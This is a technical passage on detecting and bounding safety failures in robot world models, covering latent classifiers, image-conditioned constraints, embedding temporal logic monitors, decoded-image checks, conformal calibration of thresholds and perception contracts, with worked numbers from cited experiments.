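In 60 trials per filter on the real arm with the Skittles bag, the filters with and without the penalty both prevented every spill, but the arm lifted the bag in 80 per cent of trials with the penalty and 38 per cent without it. Without the penalty, the saturated margin was good enough to prevent failure but too crude to guide the arm to a safe way of finishing the task. The same weakness would affect the fiber defect and any other error bound that relies on the size of the margin.

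Even the smoothed output is scaled to latent distance rather than to metres or a number of sweets. It falls by roughly β per unit of latent distance, along lines whose midpoints may not correspond to any physical scene. It indicates physical closeness to failure only if latent distance does.

### Defining failure with a picture

A trained classifier recognises one kind of failure, and a new prohibition needs new labels and new training. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user specify the prohibition while the robot is running, by supplying an image of what must not happen. If z_c is the encoding of that image, a latent state z counts as failed when:

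sim(p(z), p(z_c)) ≥ τ

The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The projector p is a small network that keeps only the features relevant to failure. Agrawal and colleagues trained it on pairs of images to make each pair's similarity match a score based on the distance between the objects in the two images. They calibrated the threshold τ on held-out pairs, counting a pair as "the same failure" if the two positions were close enough. A later section explains the calibration method. They trained the value function, which takes the constraint image as an extra input, on images drawn at random from the world model's data.

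They tested the method on a simulated car with 50 constraint images, each forbidding a circle of radius 0.5 metres around the place shown. As before, the scores concern states from which failure is unavoidable:

| Detector | Unsafe states passed as safe | Safe states flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for one fixed region | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Similarity, one fixed region | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 3.4% |
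| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 0.9% |

Being able to change the constraint seems to make detection only slightly worse, since a similarity score for one fixed region missed almost as many unsafe states. The extra misses appear when the similarity score replaces the classifier. Smaller regions were also harder, and the same filter missed 14.5 per cent of unsafe states when Agrawal and colleagues recalibrated it for a radius of 0.3 metres.

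AnySafe compares its method with three fixed classifiers, each trained on its own forbidden region, on a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table. When the constraint image showed chocolates between two of those regions, AnySafe detected the danger and none of the fixed classifiers did. Raw similarity between DINOv2 features, without the projector, gave no useful signal here either.

The projector also determines how a constraint image is interpreted. A photograph of chocolates in a corner could mean that chocolates are forbidden there, that any object is forbidden there, or that the arm's pose at that moment is forbidden. Because the projector learned from object positions, the method interprets the image as a constraint against objects in that place. Training therefore requires object positions rather than just yes-or-no labels. For a spill or a cracked glass, it isn't obvious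 what number should replace distance. The method also assumes that constraint images resemble the world model's training data.

The projected vector should be used only for the label. When a filter received only projected vectors, it kept the car safe for 50 per cent of the safe starting positions, compared with 92 per cent when it received full latent states. The projection had dropped the car's heading, which is essential for predicting where the car will be next, though not for locating it now.

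### Temporal logic over embeddings

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) builds whole formulas from reference images. An atomic proposition in this logic consists of a set of target embeddings, a distance function, a threshold ε, and a rule for combining the distances to several targets. A typical proposition is true when the distance from the current embedding to the nearest target is at most ε. The operators "not", "and" and "until" combine propositions as in linear temporal logic (LTL), and a monitor evaluates the formula while the robot runs.

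In their worked example, the targets show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and ε is 0.409. Over four consecutive frames, the distance to the nearest target is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The first three distances are below ε, so the proposition "not grasped" is true in those frames. It is false in the fourth, when the gripper has closed on the object, so the formula "always not grasped" fails there.

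No detector has to be trained for a new proposition. It needs reference images and some labelled frames for setting the threshold. Kapoor and colleagues tested this on the following tasks:

- A simulated car drove between marked corners, with an encoder from AnySafe's world model. For reaching one corner, precision was 0.87 and recall 0.83. The monitor agreed with the true state in 98.6 per cent of frames, but these rates imply that the car was at the corner in only about 5 per cent of them, so a monitor that never reported the corner would have agreed about 95 per cent of the time.
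- In three simulated manipulation tasks, the F1 score was 0.961 for picking up and placing an object, 0.897 for stacking blocks and 0.593 for sorting them by colour. The average, 0.817, was slightly above the 0.790 of the best alternative monitor.
- In five recorded episodes from real robots, the average F1 score for recognising the phases of a task was 0.813. A vision-language model scored 0.390, but it was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from 2024, so the comparison says little about current ones.

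The monitor got the order of the phases right in four of the five real episodes. In the fifth, the phases overlapped in latent space.

### When closeness tracks the predicate

A distance threshold labels every state correctly only if all the states where the predicate holds are closer to the targets than any state where it doesn't. The grasping example only just meets this condition. The distance rose by 0.024 when the gripper grasped the object, less than in either of the two steps where the predicate stayed the same (0.047 and then 0.029). The threshold worked because it lay in the narrow gap between 0.403 and 0.427, and a change of lighting or camera angle could easily move the distances by more than the width of that gap.

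Closeness is therefore most likely to track a predicate that explains most of the visible difference between scenes, such as the position of a car in an otherwise unchanging arena. It works poorly when the violation is small in the image, like one sweet on a table, or when something harmless changes a lot. It fails completely when the encoder maps safe and unsafe scenes to the same latent state, as happens with hot and cool wax seen through a colour camera. Before choosing a threshold, an engineer can plot the distances for labelled safe and unsafe frames, including frames from just before and just after the predicate changes. If the two sets of distances overlap, no threshold will separate them, and the engineer has to choose between a learned projector and a trained classifier.

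Reference images also limit the detector to failures the engineer anticipated. If a proposition means "close to a known failure", the monitor treats every failure that looks different from the examples as safe. As with DINO-WM's goal images, a predicate such as "touches a wall" would need far too many reference images. The logic also allows a state to be defined as safe only when it is close to a known safe image. An unfamiliar scene then causes a false alarm, which is usually better than a missed failure, but a robot in a changing environment may stop constantly.

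## Decoding the latent state and checking the predicate there

The detectors described so far label a latent state directly. The alternative is to decode the predicted latent state first and check the predicate on the output. For the warehouse robot, the world model predicts ẑ, a decoder D turns it into an image, and an ordinary image detector d checks whether the image shows the robot touching a pallet. The decoder can also output a list of object positions or named events. If it returns positions in metres, the predicate can be a written inequality, like the unicycle's rule about its distance from the obstacle.

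When a verdict is wrong, a person can look at the decoded image that the detector judged, whereas they could hardly interpret a vector of several hundred numbers. Engineers can also reuse a detector they have already tested on real images. But the decoder adds its own errors, and the generated images may look unlike anything in the detector's training data.

### Why a decoded image can look better informed than it is

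Decoding adds no information, because d(D(z)) is a function of z and so gives the same answer for every physical state in a fiber. A decoder that draws random samples adds none either, since its randomness is independent of the physical state.

The decoded image can still look accurate, because the decoder has learned what scenes usually look like and fills in whatever z leaves open. Suppose 5 per cent of aisles contain a pallet, but the latent state no longer records whether a given aisle does. The floor has a brightness of 0.8 and the pallet 0.2. A decoder that minimises squared error outputs the average, 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.77, which looks like bare floor. A detector applied to its images would classify 95 per cent of aisles correctly but miss every pallet. A decoder trained to produce realistic images might instead output a sharp pallet in a random 5 per cent of cases. The detector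 would then classify about 90 per cent of aisles correctly and miss 95 per cent of the pallets.

### Hazards that vanish and scenes that never happened

The decoder may leave out a hazard even when the latent state contains it. An obstacle of 4 by 4 pixels fills 16 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64-by-64 image. If it differs from the floor by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, erasing it adds 0.5² × 16/4,096, or about 0.001, to the mean squared error. Getting every pixel wrong by 0.03 adds about the same error. If the obstacle appears in only one frame in 50, a decoder that always erases it adds just 0.00002 to the average loss over the data set.

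If the reconstruction loss also trains the encoder, an obstacle missing from the decoded image may be missing from the latent state too, and then no detector can recover it. If the decoder is trained afterwards on a frozen encoder, as with DINO-WM, the latent state may still contain the obstacle. A detector on the latent state could then catch a hazard that a check on the decoded image would miss.

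Pixel error is also a poor measure of how accurately a model predicts objects that do stay in the picture. In *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models*, Mao, Dai and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of predicting a simulated cart and pole. With the pole near upright, a standard world model's decoded images had a mean squared error of 0.0031 ten steps ahead, and the pole's angle was off by 25 degrees on average. A predictor that worked with object positions had an only slightly lower image error, 0.0023, but its angle error was under 5 degrees. The pole counted as unsafe at 45 degrees, so a 25-degree error could easily change the label.

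The opposite fault is a decoder that outputs a false scene. Mao and colleagues show decoded images that duplicate or lose objects, which they attribute to predicted latent states unlike any in the decoder's training data. A person would notice a duplicated lunar lander at once. A clean image of a cup standing on a table when the cup has tipped over is more dangerous, because both the detector and the person checking it would accept the image. The person can see from the image what the detector evaluated, but not whether the predicted scene is true.

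### Predicting object positions

To avoid these faults, Mao and colleagues built a "foundation world model" that has no learned decoder:

- The Segment Anything Model, a pretrained image network, outlines the objects in the recent frames.
- A program reduces each object to the position of its centre.
- A large language model receives these positions and the robot's actions as text, and predicts the next positions.
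- A program checks the predicate on the predicted positions. The pole must be within 45 degrees of vertical, or the lander's horizontal position must be between 8 and 12 on a scale from 0 to 20.

The robot's controller still needs an image at each step, so another program copies the last frame and moves the pixels of each object to its predicted position. This avoids the duplicated and lost objects, but it can't show a forklift that enters from outside the frame. To save computation, the system also removes from the prompt any object that hasn't moved in recent frames. In the warehouse robot's case, it would predict motion without any information about a parked pallet.

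For the lunar lander, the standard world model with an image detector labelled every unsafe sequence safe at every horizon. Its F1 score was between 0.78 and 0.86 because most sequences were safe. Given four past frames, the foundation world model with GPT-3.5 labelled fewer than 1 per cent of unsafe sequences safe at every horizon from 10 to 60 steps. But its F1 score fell from 0.95 at 10 steps to 0.45 at 50, because it labelled many safe sequences unsafe at long horizons.

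The foundation world model did badly on the cart and pole. With Gemma 7B as the language model, it labelled every unsafe sequence safe at 20 and 30 steps, regardless of the number of past frames. Its F1 score was still 0.991 in one of these settings, because few sequences that start with the pole upright become unsafe. GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B are old models, and current ones might predict the motion much better. The predicted positions are readable, which helps with diagnosis. When the pole was already falling, Gemma's predicted angle was off by 20 to 35 degrees at 20 steps, so a better detector than the 45-degree rule would not have helped.

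The group's later work tries to make the latent state itself readable. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025) calls a world model physically interpretable if there is a map v from latent states to physical ones such that

v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z))

Here dyn is the latent transition model and dyn_phys is the real motion. Predicting one step and then decoding must give the same result as decoding first and letting the physical system move. If v(z) describes a car 10 metres along a road, moving at a constant 2 metres per second, both sides must put it at 12 metres a second later. The map has to return every variable that the motion depends on, so a latent state that has lost one of them can't meet this condition.

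*Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) trains a model towards this goal without exact measurements. Each training label, such as a rough position, is a noisy sample from a range around the true value. The designer supplies the form of the equations of motion, and training estimates unknown constants such as a mass. On a small camera-driven car, the lowest and steadiest error over 30 predicted steps came from training an image encoder, freezing it, and then training a second encoder to extract the physical variables.

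These experiments measured errors in the state, not in safety labels. The effect of a 10-centimetre position error on the labels depends on how often the car passes within 10 centimetres of the predicate's boundary. The equations also leave out moving objects and effects such as tyre slip. A predicate about hitting a pedestrian would need the pedestrian's position, which the car's equations don't provide.

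### Estimating how far to trust a decoded image

The same group had earlier kept the image decoder and tried to measure how reliable the resulting safety predictions were. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023) compress each 4,096-pixel image into 32 numbers, forecast the latent state, decode the forecast into an image, and use an image network to classify that image as safe or unsafe. A simulated racing car is safe while it is on the track, and a pole is safe within 6 degrees of vertical.

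To keep small but important details in the image, they added a safety loss to the autoencoder's training. It penalises the encoder and decoder when the detector's output on a reconstructed image differs from the true label. They weighted this loss by 4,096, the number of pixels, presumably so that the reconstruction loss over the whole image would not outweigh a single label. The safety loss protects only predicates that already have labels. In principle, the decoder could also reduce it by adding a faint pattern that triggers the detector but means nothing to a person. The image would then no longer reliably show what the detector was responding to.

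The detector also had to handle distorted forecasts, because one of the alternatives Mao and colleagues tested, which forecasts images directly instead of latent states, sometimes inverted the colours. Their detector for the racing car therefore checks the median brightness of the whole image to see whether the track is lighter or darker than its surroundings, then reads the pixels next to the car. This simple rule was possible because the car is always in the same place in the image.

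The system can give a probability of safety instead of a label. Mao and colleagues group predictions with similar probabilities, compare each group's average with the share that turned out safe, and use the conformal method explained in the next section to bound the difference. For the racing car, the bounds held in about 98 per cent of tests, against a target of 95 per cent. The bounds apply to a group's average, so the car may still crash after an image that was given a 0.9 probability of safety.

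A valid bound can also be too wide to be useful. With decoded forecasts for the racing car, the interval's width grew from 0.03 at 20 steps to 0.41 at 200. For a similar network that predicted a label directly from encoded images, the width at 200 steps was under 0.02. Calibration showed how unreliable the decoded forecasts had become but did not improve them.

### Decoded images compared with latent states

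Mao and colleagues also tried detectors that read the latent state without decoding it. These did particularly poorly, and the paper concludes that the latent vectors did not preserve safety information. But missing information can't explain why image detectors did better, because the decoded images came from the same kind of vectors. More probably, the vectors contained the safety information in a form that was hard for the detectors to learn to use.

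The group's 2025 study reports the opposite result. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, tested both kinds of detector on normal images and on 500 predicted images that were strongly distorted. They also tested an image detector that adapts to each image. The table gives the share of unsafe cases that each detector passed as safe:

| Task | Images | Image detector | Latent detector | Adapted image detector |
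|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | Normal | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Racing car | Distorted | 52.8% | 30.8% | 7.1% |
| Cart and pole | Normal | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Cart and pole | Distorted | 21.5% | 18.3% | 16.7% |
| Camera-driven car | Normal | 2.7% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Camera-driven car | Distorted | 18.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% |

The ordinary image detector had the lowest false-safe rate on normal images in all three tasks, and the highest on distorted ones. An engineer who compared the detectors only on real images would have chosen the one that fails most often on predictions.

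The adapted detector makes several altered copies of an image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and averages its predictions for them. It then adjusts its weights slightly to make that average more confident, and predicts again. This needs no new labels, and it cut the false-safe rate for the racing car from 52.8 to 7.1 per cent. Most of the errors on the racing car must have come from misreading distorted images, since the adaptation added no information to the images.

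The gain for the cart and pole was much smaller, perhaps because rotating an image can change the pole angle it shows, and the predicate depends on that angle. Adaptation also can't help when the decoder produces a clean image but leaves out the hazard, because every altered copy would look safe too and the detector would only become more confident in its wrong answer.

The comparison used 500 images that Mao and colleagues chose for their distortion, so the rates are weak evidence about typical predictions. They also labelled the images by hand. If they labelled each image by what it showed, an image that wrongly showed the car on the track counted as safe, and a detector that called it safe was scored as correct. The test would then measure how well a detector reads generated images, not whether the decoder had left out or made up the part of the scene that determines safety.

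### Decoding into events

Predicates can also be checked without decoding the latent state into pixels. *EV-WM* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) adds an event predictor to a world model of the same type as DINO-WM. The predictor takes the predicted image features and returns named quantities, such as whether the drawer is open, whether an object is near the gripper, and how far an object has moved. The training labels come from simulator variables. For example, an object is labeled "near" when its distance from the gripper is below a threshold.

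This approach is close to a set of latent classifiers, but outputs such as distances let a person check the verdict and let a program apply written rules. The thresholds need to be defined carefully. Wang and colleagues found that labels based only on distance were too permissive for "the bottle is on the rack". The benchmark's definition also requires the bottle to touch the rack, so they used it for the final success label.

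A planner then scores each candidate sequence of actions by the predicted events:

S = 1.0 × task progress + 0.5 × consistency with the task's rules + 0.25 × physical feasibility − 0.1 × uncertainty

It combines this score with the usual distance to the goal in feature space. In a maze with random goals, success rose from 90 to 94 per cent when the feature distance had a weight of 10, but fell to 84 per cent when the weight was 1. In a task with a wall, the planner reached 46 of 50 goals instead of 44.

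In robot manipulation, the scorer almost perfectly separated successes from failures on 1,600 imagined action sequences (an AUC of 0.994, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The planner also found actions that scored higher than a recorded demonstration in about 90 per cent of cases. But when the simulator executed the planner's actions, they succeeded in only 75 of 100 trials, while replaying the demonstrations succeeded in 87. A rule that departed from the demonstration only when the score was clearly better succeeded in 88. Good separation on imagined sequences was therefore weak evidence that the highest-scoring actions would work.

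These experiments measured task success, not safety, and a weighted sum is a poor way to enforce a prohibition. If the terms run from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.2 in task progress outweighs a loss of 0.7 in physical feasibility, because feasibility has a weight of 0.25 and the loss lowers the total by only 0.175. A safety event should rule out the action sequence regardless of its other scores.

The event predictor also receives the planned actions and recent image features, so its output doesn't depend on the predicted latent state alone. It could learn that closing the gripper and raising the arm usually means "object lifted", and predict a lift even when the predicted features don't show one. Swapping the predicted features between test cases while keeping the other inputs fixed can test for this. If the accuracy barely changes, the event predictor is relying mostly on the actions.

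### A test on the same moments

Before relying on decoded images, an engineer should run the same detector on real and decoded images of the same moments. This requires held-out recordings with labels for what really happened. For each labelled frame, the detector judges three kinds of image:

- the real image
- a reconstruction, made by encoding and decoding the real image
- decoded predictions of that moment, made by starting a few steps earlier and following the recorded actions, with a separate prediction for each depth

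All of them keep the label of the real frame, so an image that omits the hazard counts as a miss even if it looks perfectly safe. Suppose the recordings contain 200 unsafe frames and the test gives these results:

| Image | Unsafe frames passed as safe | False-safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 4 | 2% |
| Reconstruction | 14 | 7% |
| Predicted 5 steps ahead | 20 | 10% |
| Predicted 20 steps ahead | 50 | 25% |

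The detector misses 2 per cent by itself. Encoding and decoding add about 5 points, and prediction adds another 3 points at 5 steps and 18 points at 20 steps. The split is approximate because errors can cancel. If chance affects the outcome, some of the misses at greater depth are unavoidable, since the recording shows only one of the possible futures. Using the same frames at every depth ensures the rise doesn't come from harder examples.

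The most useful images to look at are those where the detector caught the hazard in the real frame but missed it in the decoded one. If the hazard is visible in the decoded image, training the detector on decoded images with the real labels may fix the problem. If the hazard is missing from a reconstruction, a detector trained on the latent state can help locate the fault. If that detector catches the hazard, the decoder is losing it, and the engineer can improve the decoder or label the latent state directly.

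## Bounding the detector's error

Testing a detector on held-out recordings measures its error only on those recordings, but a safety proof must cover cases that nobody has recorded. Two methods can bound the error in such cases. Conformal calibration sets the detector's threshold so that the probability of missing a new hazard is at most a chosen value. A proof can add this value to the probabilities of other failures. A perception contract lists the outputs that a perception system may give in each true state, and a proof then checks that the robot stays safe for every listed output.

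### The lemma behind conformal calibration

Random quantities are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but successive frames of a video are not, because each frame resembles the one before it.

Suppose a detector gives every hazard a score, its predicted probability of failure. An engineer has the scores of n recorded hazards, and the robot then meets one more. If all n + 1 scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new one is equally likely to take any place when they are sorted from lowest to highest. Therefore:

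Pr(the new score is among the k lowest) = k/(n + 1)

The engineer sets the threshold ε to the k-th lowest of the n recorded scores, and the robot accepts an action only if its score is below ε. A new hazard's score is below ε exactly when it is among the k lowest of all n + 1 scores, so the robot accepts the hazard with probability k/(n + 1). Ties can only reduce this probability. To keep it at or below a target α, the engineer sets k to α(n + 1), rounded down.

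The argument does not depend on how good the detector is. A poor detector gives some hazards very low scores, which pushes the threshold down until the robot refuses nearly everything. The argument does require enough recorded hazards for k to be at least 1, which means at least 999 for a target of 0.001.

### The rice-pouring threshold

Kim and colleagues used this method on the robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle. Their calibration data were the 50 spills described earlier, each scored by the highest failure probability the model predicted for it. With a target of 0.12, the rank is 0.12 × 51 = 6.12, rounded down to 6, and the bound is 6/51, or about 0.118.

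The sixth-lowest score was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. The colour-only filter therefore stops the arm whenever the predicted chance of a spill reaches 2 per cent. Kim and colleagues then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one (95 per cent intervals in brackets):

| Filter | Full bottle: rice spilled | Empty bottle: pour allowed |
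|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% (6–27%) | 18% (9–32%) |
| Colour and touch | 14% (6–27%) | 60% (45–73%) |

Fourteen per cent is seven spills, which is consistent with a bound that allows about six on average. Calibration made the two filters equally likely to miss a spill, but the colour-only filter reached that rate by rejecting most harmless pours.

The bound limits the share of spills that the filter accepts, which is different from the risk that an accepted pour will spill. Over all 100 trials, the colour-only filter allowed 16 pours, of which 7 (44 per cent) spilled rice. The filter with touch allowed 37, of which 7 (19 per cent) spilled. Both rates are above the bound of 12 per cent, since the risk of an allowed pour also depends on how often the bottle is full and how many harmless pours the filter allows.

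Each calibration trial contributed one score, even though it contained several action chunks, so the bound covers the whole trial. The bound holds because Kim and colleagues ended a trial as soon as the filter intervened. If the arm had paused and then resumed pouring, it would have started from situations absent from the calibration data.

### What the average hides

The 12 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets that the researchers might have collected. A different 50 spills would have given a different threshold, and some thresholds accept more spills than others. The true acceptance rate exceeds 20 per cent only if at most five of the 50 calibration scores fall in the lowest fifth of the distribution of spill scores. On average ten would fall there, and the binomial probability of five or fewer is about 4.8 per cent. So about one in 20 teams that follow the procedure correctly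 could end up with a filter that accepts more than a fifth of spills.

A team that wants 95 per cent confidence that its own filter meets the limit has to choose a lower threshold. With 50 spills and a limit of 12 per cent, it would use the second-lowest score instead of the sixth-lowest (the third-lowest gives 94.9 per cent). The filter would then refuse more pours, but more calibration data would reduce the extra refusals.

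The bound also averages over types of hazard, which is why a threshold set to accept about 2 per cent of hazards in the maze accepted 15.3 per cent of block hazards. An engineer can calibrate a separate threshold for each known type and have the robot accept an action only if it passes all of them. With a 2 per cent target, each type needs at least 49 examples, and the method gives no bound for types that nobody has recorded.

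The bound also does not carry over to a robot that behaves differently from the one that produced the calibration data. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) concerns this problem for world models, and a later section covers changes in behavior caused by a planner.

### Errors over many steps

A detector that labels every step of a run has many chances to make a mistake. The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step:

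Pr(a miss at some step) ≤ Pr(a miss at step 1) + … + Pr(a miss at step T)

With a miss probability of 0.001 per step, the bound over 100 steps is 0.1. The inequality holds whether or not the misses are independent. If they are, the exact probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095, so the bound is only slightly too high. If the misses tend to cluster in a few runs, the true probability could be much lower. At 1,000 steps, the bound reaches 1 and is useless.

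Trajectory-level calibration avoids summing per-step error bounds by scoring each recorded run on its worst step, so the bound applies to the whole run. A target of 0.1 per run requires at least 9 recorded runs with a hazard. Meeting that target with a per-step bound of 0.001 requires at least 999 separate hazards. New runs must resemble the recorded ones in both kind and length, because longer runs have more opportunities for a bad step.

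Calibrating on whole runs also accounts for the dependence between frames. Counting a hundred frames of one spill as a hundred exchangeable examples makes the calibration set look much larger than it is. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, calibrate at the level of trajectories for this reason, though they calibrate a limit on the world model's uncertainty.

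Seo and colleagues illustrate the need for such a limit with a simulated car that drives into a forbidden region missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car jumps to a safe place. A detector could correctly label that predicted state safe, and the car would still fail. They therefore train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat a prediction as a failure if the networks disagree by more than a threshold.

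The filter's threshold was set using familiar situations because there were no labelled examples of unfamiliar ones. This guarantees that the filter classifies a familiar transition as familiar with at least a chosen probability, which limits false alarms but does not bound the share of unfamiliar hazards that the filter misses.

### Perception contracts

Conformal calibration allows a small share of errors of any size. A perception contract allows errors at every step but limits their size. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give a formal definition. Let o(x, e) be the output of the perception system in true state x and environment e, where the environment covers factors such as lighting. A contract M gives each state x a set M(x) of allowed outputs, and it must meet two conditions over a stated range of states and environments:

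- Conformance: o(x, e) is always in M(x).
- Correctness: the robot stays safe even if, at every step, an adversary chooses its perception output from M(x).

If the range of states includes every state the robot can reach, the real robot is safe, because its actual outputs are among those the proof allowed. The reachable states depend on the perception system, but the argument need not be circular, because Li and colleagues point out that a very crude overestimate of those states is enough to start with.

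A simple car shows how the second condition works. The car must stay within 1 metre of the lane's centre. It is d metres off centre, perceives an offset of d̂, and corrects by half of d̂, so its next offset is d − 0.5·d̂. Let the contract allow any d̂ within r metres of d. The size of the next offset is then at most:

0.5·|d| + 0.5·r

When the car is at the edge of its permitted range, |d| = 1, and the next offset stays within 1 metre as long as r is at most 1. At the centre of the lane, r can be as large as 2. The car therefore stays in its lane despite errors of up to a metre at every step, in any pattern.

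Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues did this for a realistic lane-keeping system in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021). The perception network, LaneNet, takes a 512 by 256 pixel image, and further processing turns its output into the car's distance from the lane centre and the difference between its heading and the lane's. Hsieh and colleagues ran the network on simulated images and used regression to find the centre of each allowed set. They then made each set as large as safety permitted and used the program-analysis tool CBMC to check the controller with the contract in place of the network.

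They derived the size of the sets from the safety requirement, which assured correctness, so they only had to test conformance. They did this by comparing the contract with the network's outputs across simulated roads and lighting conditions. The match was over 90 per cent under some conditions, and finer contracts and a narrower range of environments improved it. In other parts of the state space, the safe sets matched the network poorly. Even a 90 per cent match can leave one output in ten outside the contract, and the proof does not cover a run that includes such an output. The contract can't be used to show that a single bad frame is harmless, though it may well be, because a car moves little between frames.

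Li and colleagues work in the other direction, from data to safety. In one of their case studies, an aircraft lands using a camera, starting 2,300 metres out on a 3-degree slope. They sample aircraft states and lighting conditions, fit the centre of each allowed set, and choose a radius that covers a target share of the outputs. If the safety proof fails, their algorithm narrows the range of environments until the proof succeeds or the algorithm finds a counterexample. This produces a set of lighting conditions in which the landing is provably safe relative to the contract. The method can also identify conditions that may be unsafe, such as a low sun.

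To judge conformance, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. If a share p̂ of n sampled outputs falls inside the contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies:

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For δ = 0.01 and a gap of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality requires 23,026 samples. If every one of them conforms, the engineer can claim that at least 99 per cent of outputs do. An exact binomial calculation supports the same claim after only 459 samples without a failure.

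The inequality applies to a contract fixed before the samples were drawn, but the algorithm of Li and colleagues fits the contract to the same samples it uses to estimate conformance, which tends to make p̂ too high. Testing on a fresh sample would correct this. A larger problem is that the safety proof requires every output to conform. If 1 per cent of outputs may fall outside the contract at each step, the upper bound on the chance of a violation reaches 1 after 100 steps. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still says that researchers check conformance empirically because perception systems are so complex.

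A simple contract for the warehouse robot's yes-or-no detector might require the output "unsafe" when a pallet is within 0.2 metres, allow either answer between 0.2 and 0.5 metres, and require "safe" beyond that. No detector can satisfy this contract if an empty aisle and one with a pallet within 0.2 metres share a fiber. The proof also relies on known equations of motion, which a robot with a learned world model may not have.

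### Barriers that allow for measurement error

A contract limits the outputs that a true state can produce, but a controller needs the inverse, the set of true states that could have produced the output it received. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reports that learned inverse contracts can support safe control. Dean and colleagues' measurement-robust barriers (2021) use the same idea. Li and colleagues describe these barriers as a way to design safe controllers when the state is uncertain.

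Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, and let the barrier be B = d − 1, where d is its distance from the wall in metres. The barrier condition dB/dt ≥ −αB limits its speed towards the wall to α(d − 1). With α = 1 per second and d = 2 metres, it may approach at up to 1 metre per second. If its distance estimate d̂ can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, the true distance may be only d̂ − 0.2, so a limit of α(d̂ − 1.2) is needed to satisfy the condition for every distance consistent with the estimate. At an estimated 2 metres, the robot may then approach at only 0.8 metres per second.

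In latent space, an error in one physical variable affects several coordinates, so a fixed allowance is hard to choose. Wu and colleagues calculate the allowance at every step for their simulated drone with a hanging load. They assume positions and velocities are known to within 0.05 and angles to within 0.02. They pass the resulting box of possible physical states through the encoder one layer at a time, enlarging the set where necessary so that it contains every possible latent state.

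The result is a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre c and several directions g₁, g₂ and so on. Each of its points is the centre plus some multiple, between −1 and 1, of each direction. For a linear barrier h(z) = w·z + b, the lowest value over the zonotope has an exact formula:

min h = h(c) − (|w·g₁| + |w·g₂| + …)

If h is 0.05 at the centre of the set and three directions contribute 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, the lowest value of h over the set is −0.02. A controller that checks only the centre would treat the drone as safe, while one that checks the whole set would start to correct its course.

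This happened in 135 of 3,324 barrier evaluations across the five test runs, 119 of them involving vertical clearance. Wu and colleagues call these cases in which the centre falsely certifies safety. That description is probably too strong, because the worst state in the set need not be the real one, so some of the 135 may have been false alarms. But the early corrections seem to have helped, given the drone's five successful runs.

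Wu and colleagues also tried a fixed allowance of 0.031, the average over all barriers and steps, but the drone cleared the gate in only two runs. The set calculation gave an average allowance of 0.070 for vertical clearance, so the fixed allowance was less than half of what was needed there. For the barrier on the load's swing, the fixed allowance was about five times too large, which restricts the controller for no benefit.

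Transition errors still kept the full guarantee from applying to this drone. The drone's encoder also takes physical variables as input. Extending the method to a camera would require a set containing every image the robot might see from a given range of positions, and nobody has a simple description of such a set.

### Conformal bounds from images to plans

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, start from camera images and use conformal calibration in place of known error limits. They calibrate both the transition model and the detector, and then plan as follows:

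- From a set of calibration transitions, they find an error region large enough to contain a share 1 − δ/T of the prediction errors, where T is the number of steps in a plan. Adding up over the steps, the chance that any error in the plan falls outside its region is at most δ.
- The planner carries these regions forward to form a tube, which surrounds each planned latent state with the states that the robot might actually reach.
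- They score the detector on images that violate the constraint, much as Kim and colleagues used only spills, and raise its threshold to η so that it passes at most a chosen share of them as safe.
- The planner keeps the tube inside the part of latent space that holds 90 per cent of the calibration states, and requires the detector's score to stay above η everywhere in the tube.

The last condition means that the planned state must score at least η + τ, where τ allows for the width of the tube. If η is 0.3 and τ is 0.2, the planned state must score at least 0.5. A narrower tube lets plans pass closer to the obstacle.

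They tested the planner in simulation on three tasks: moving a two-joint arm while avoiding certain angles, carrying a cube with a gripper while keeping it below 9 centimetres, and moving a rope past an obstacle with a pair of arms. Each task had 35 combinations of start and goal. The table gives the share of trials without a violation. The latent safety filter is the type that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy developed.

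| Planner | Two-joint arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated tubes | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Same constraints, no tubes | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| No constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |

Removing the tubes caused many more violations with the cube and the rope. The tubes had little effect on performance, although the arms moved the rope to its goal slightly less often with them (89 per cent of trials) than without them (92 per cent). Thirty-five safe trials out of 35 are consistent with a true safety rate as low as 92 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

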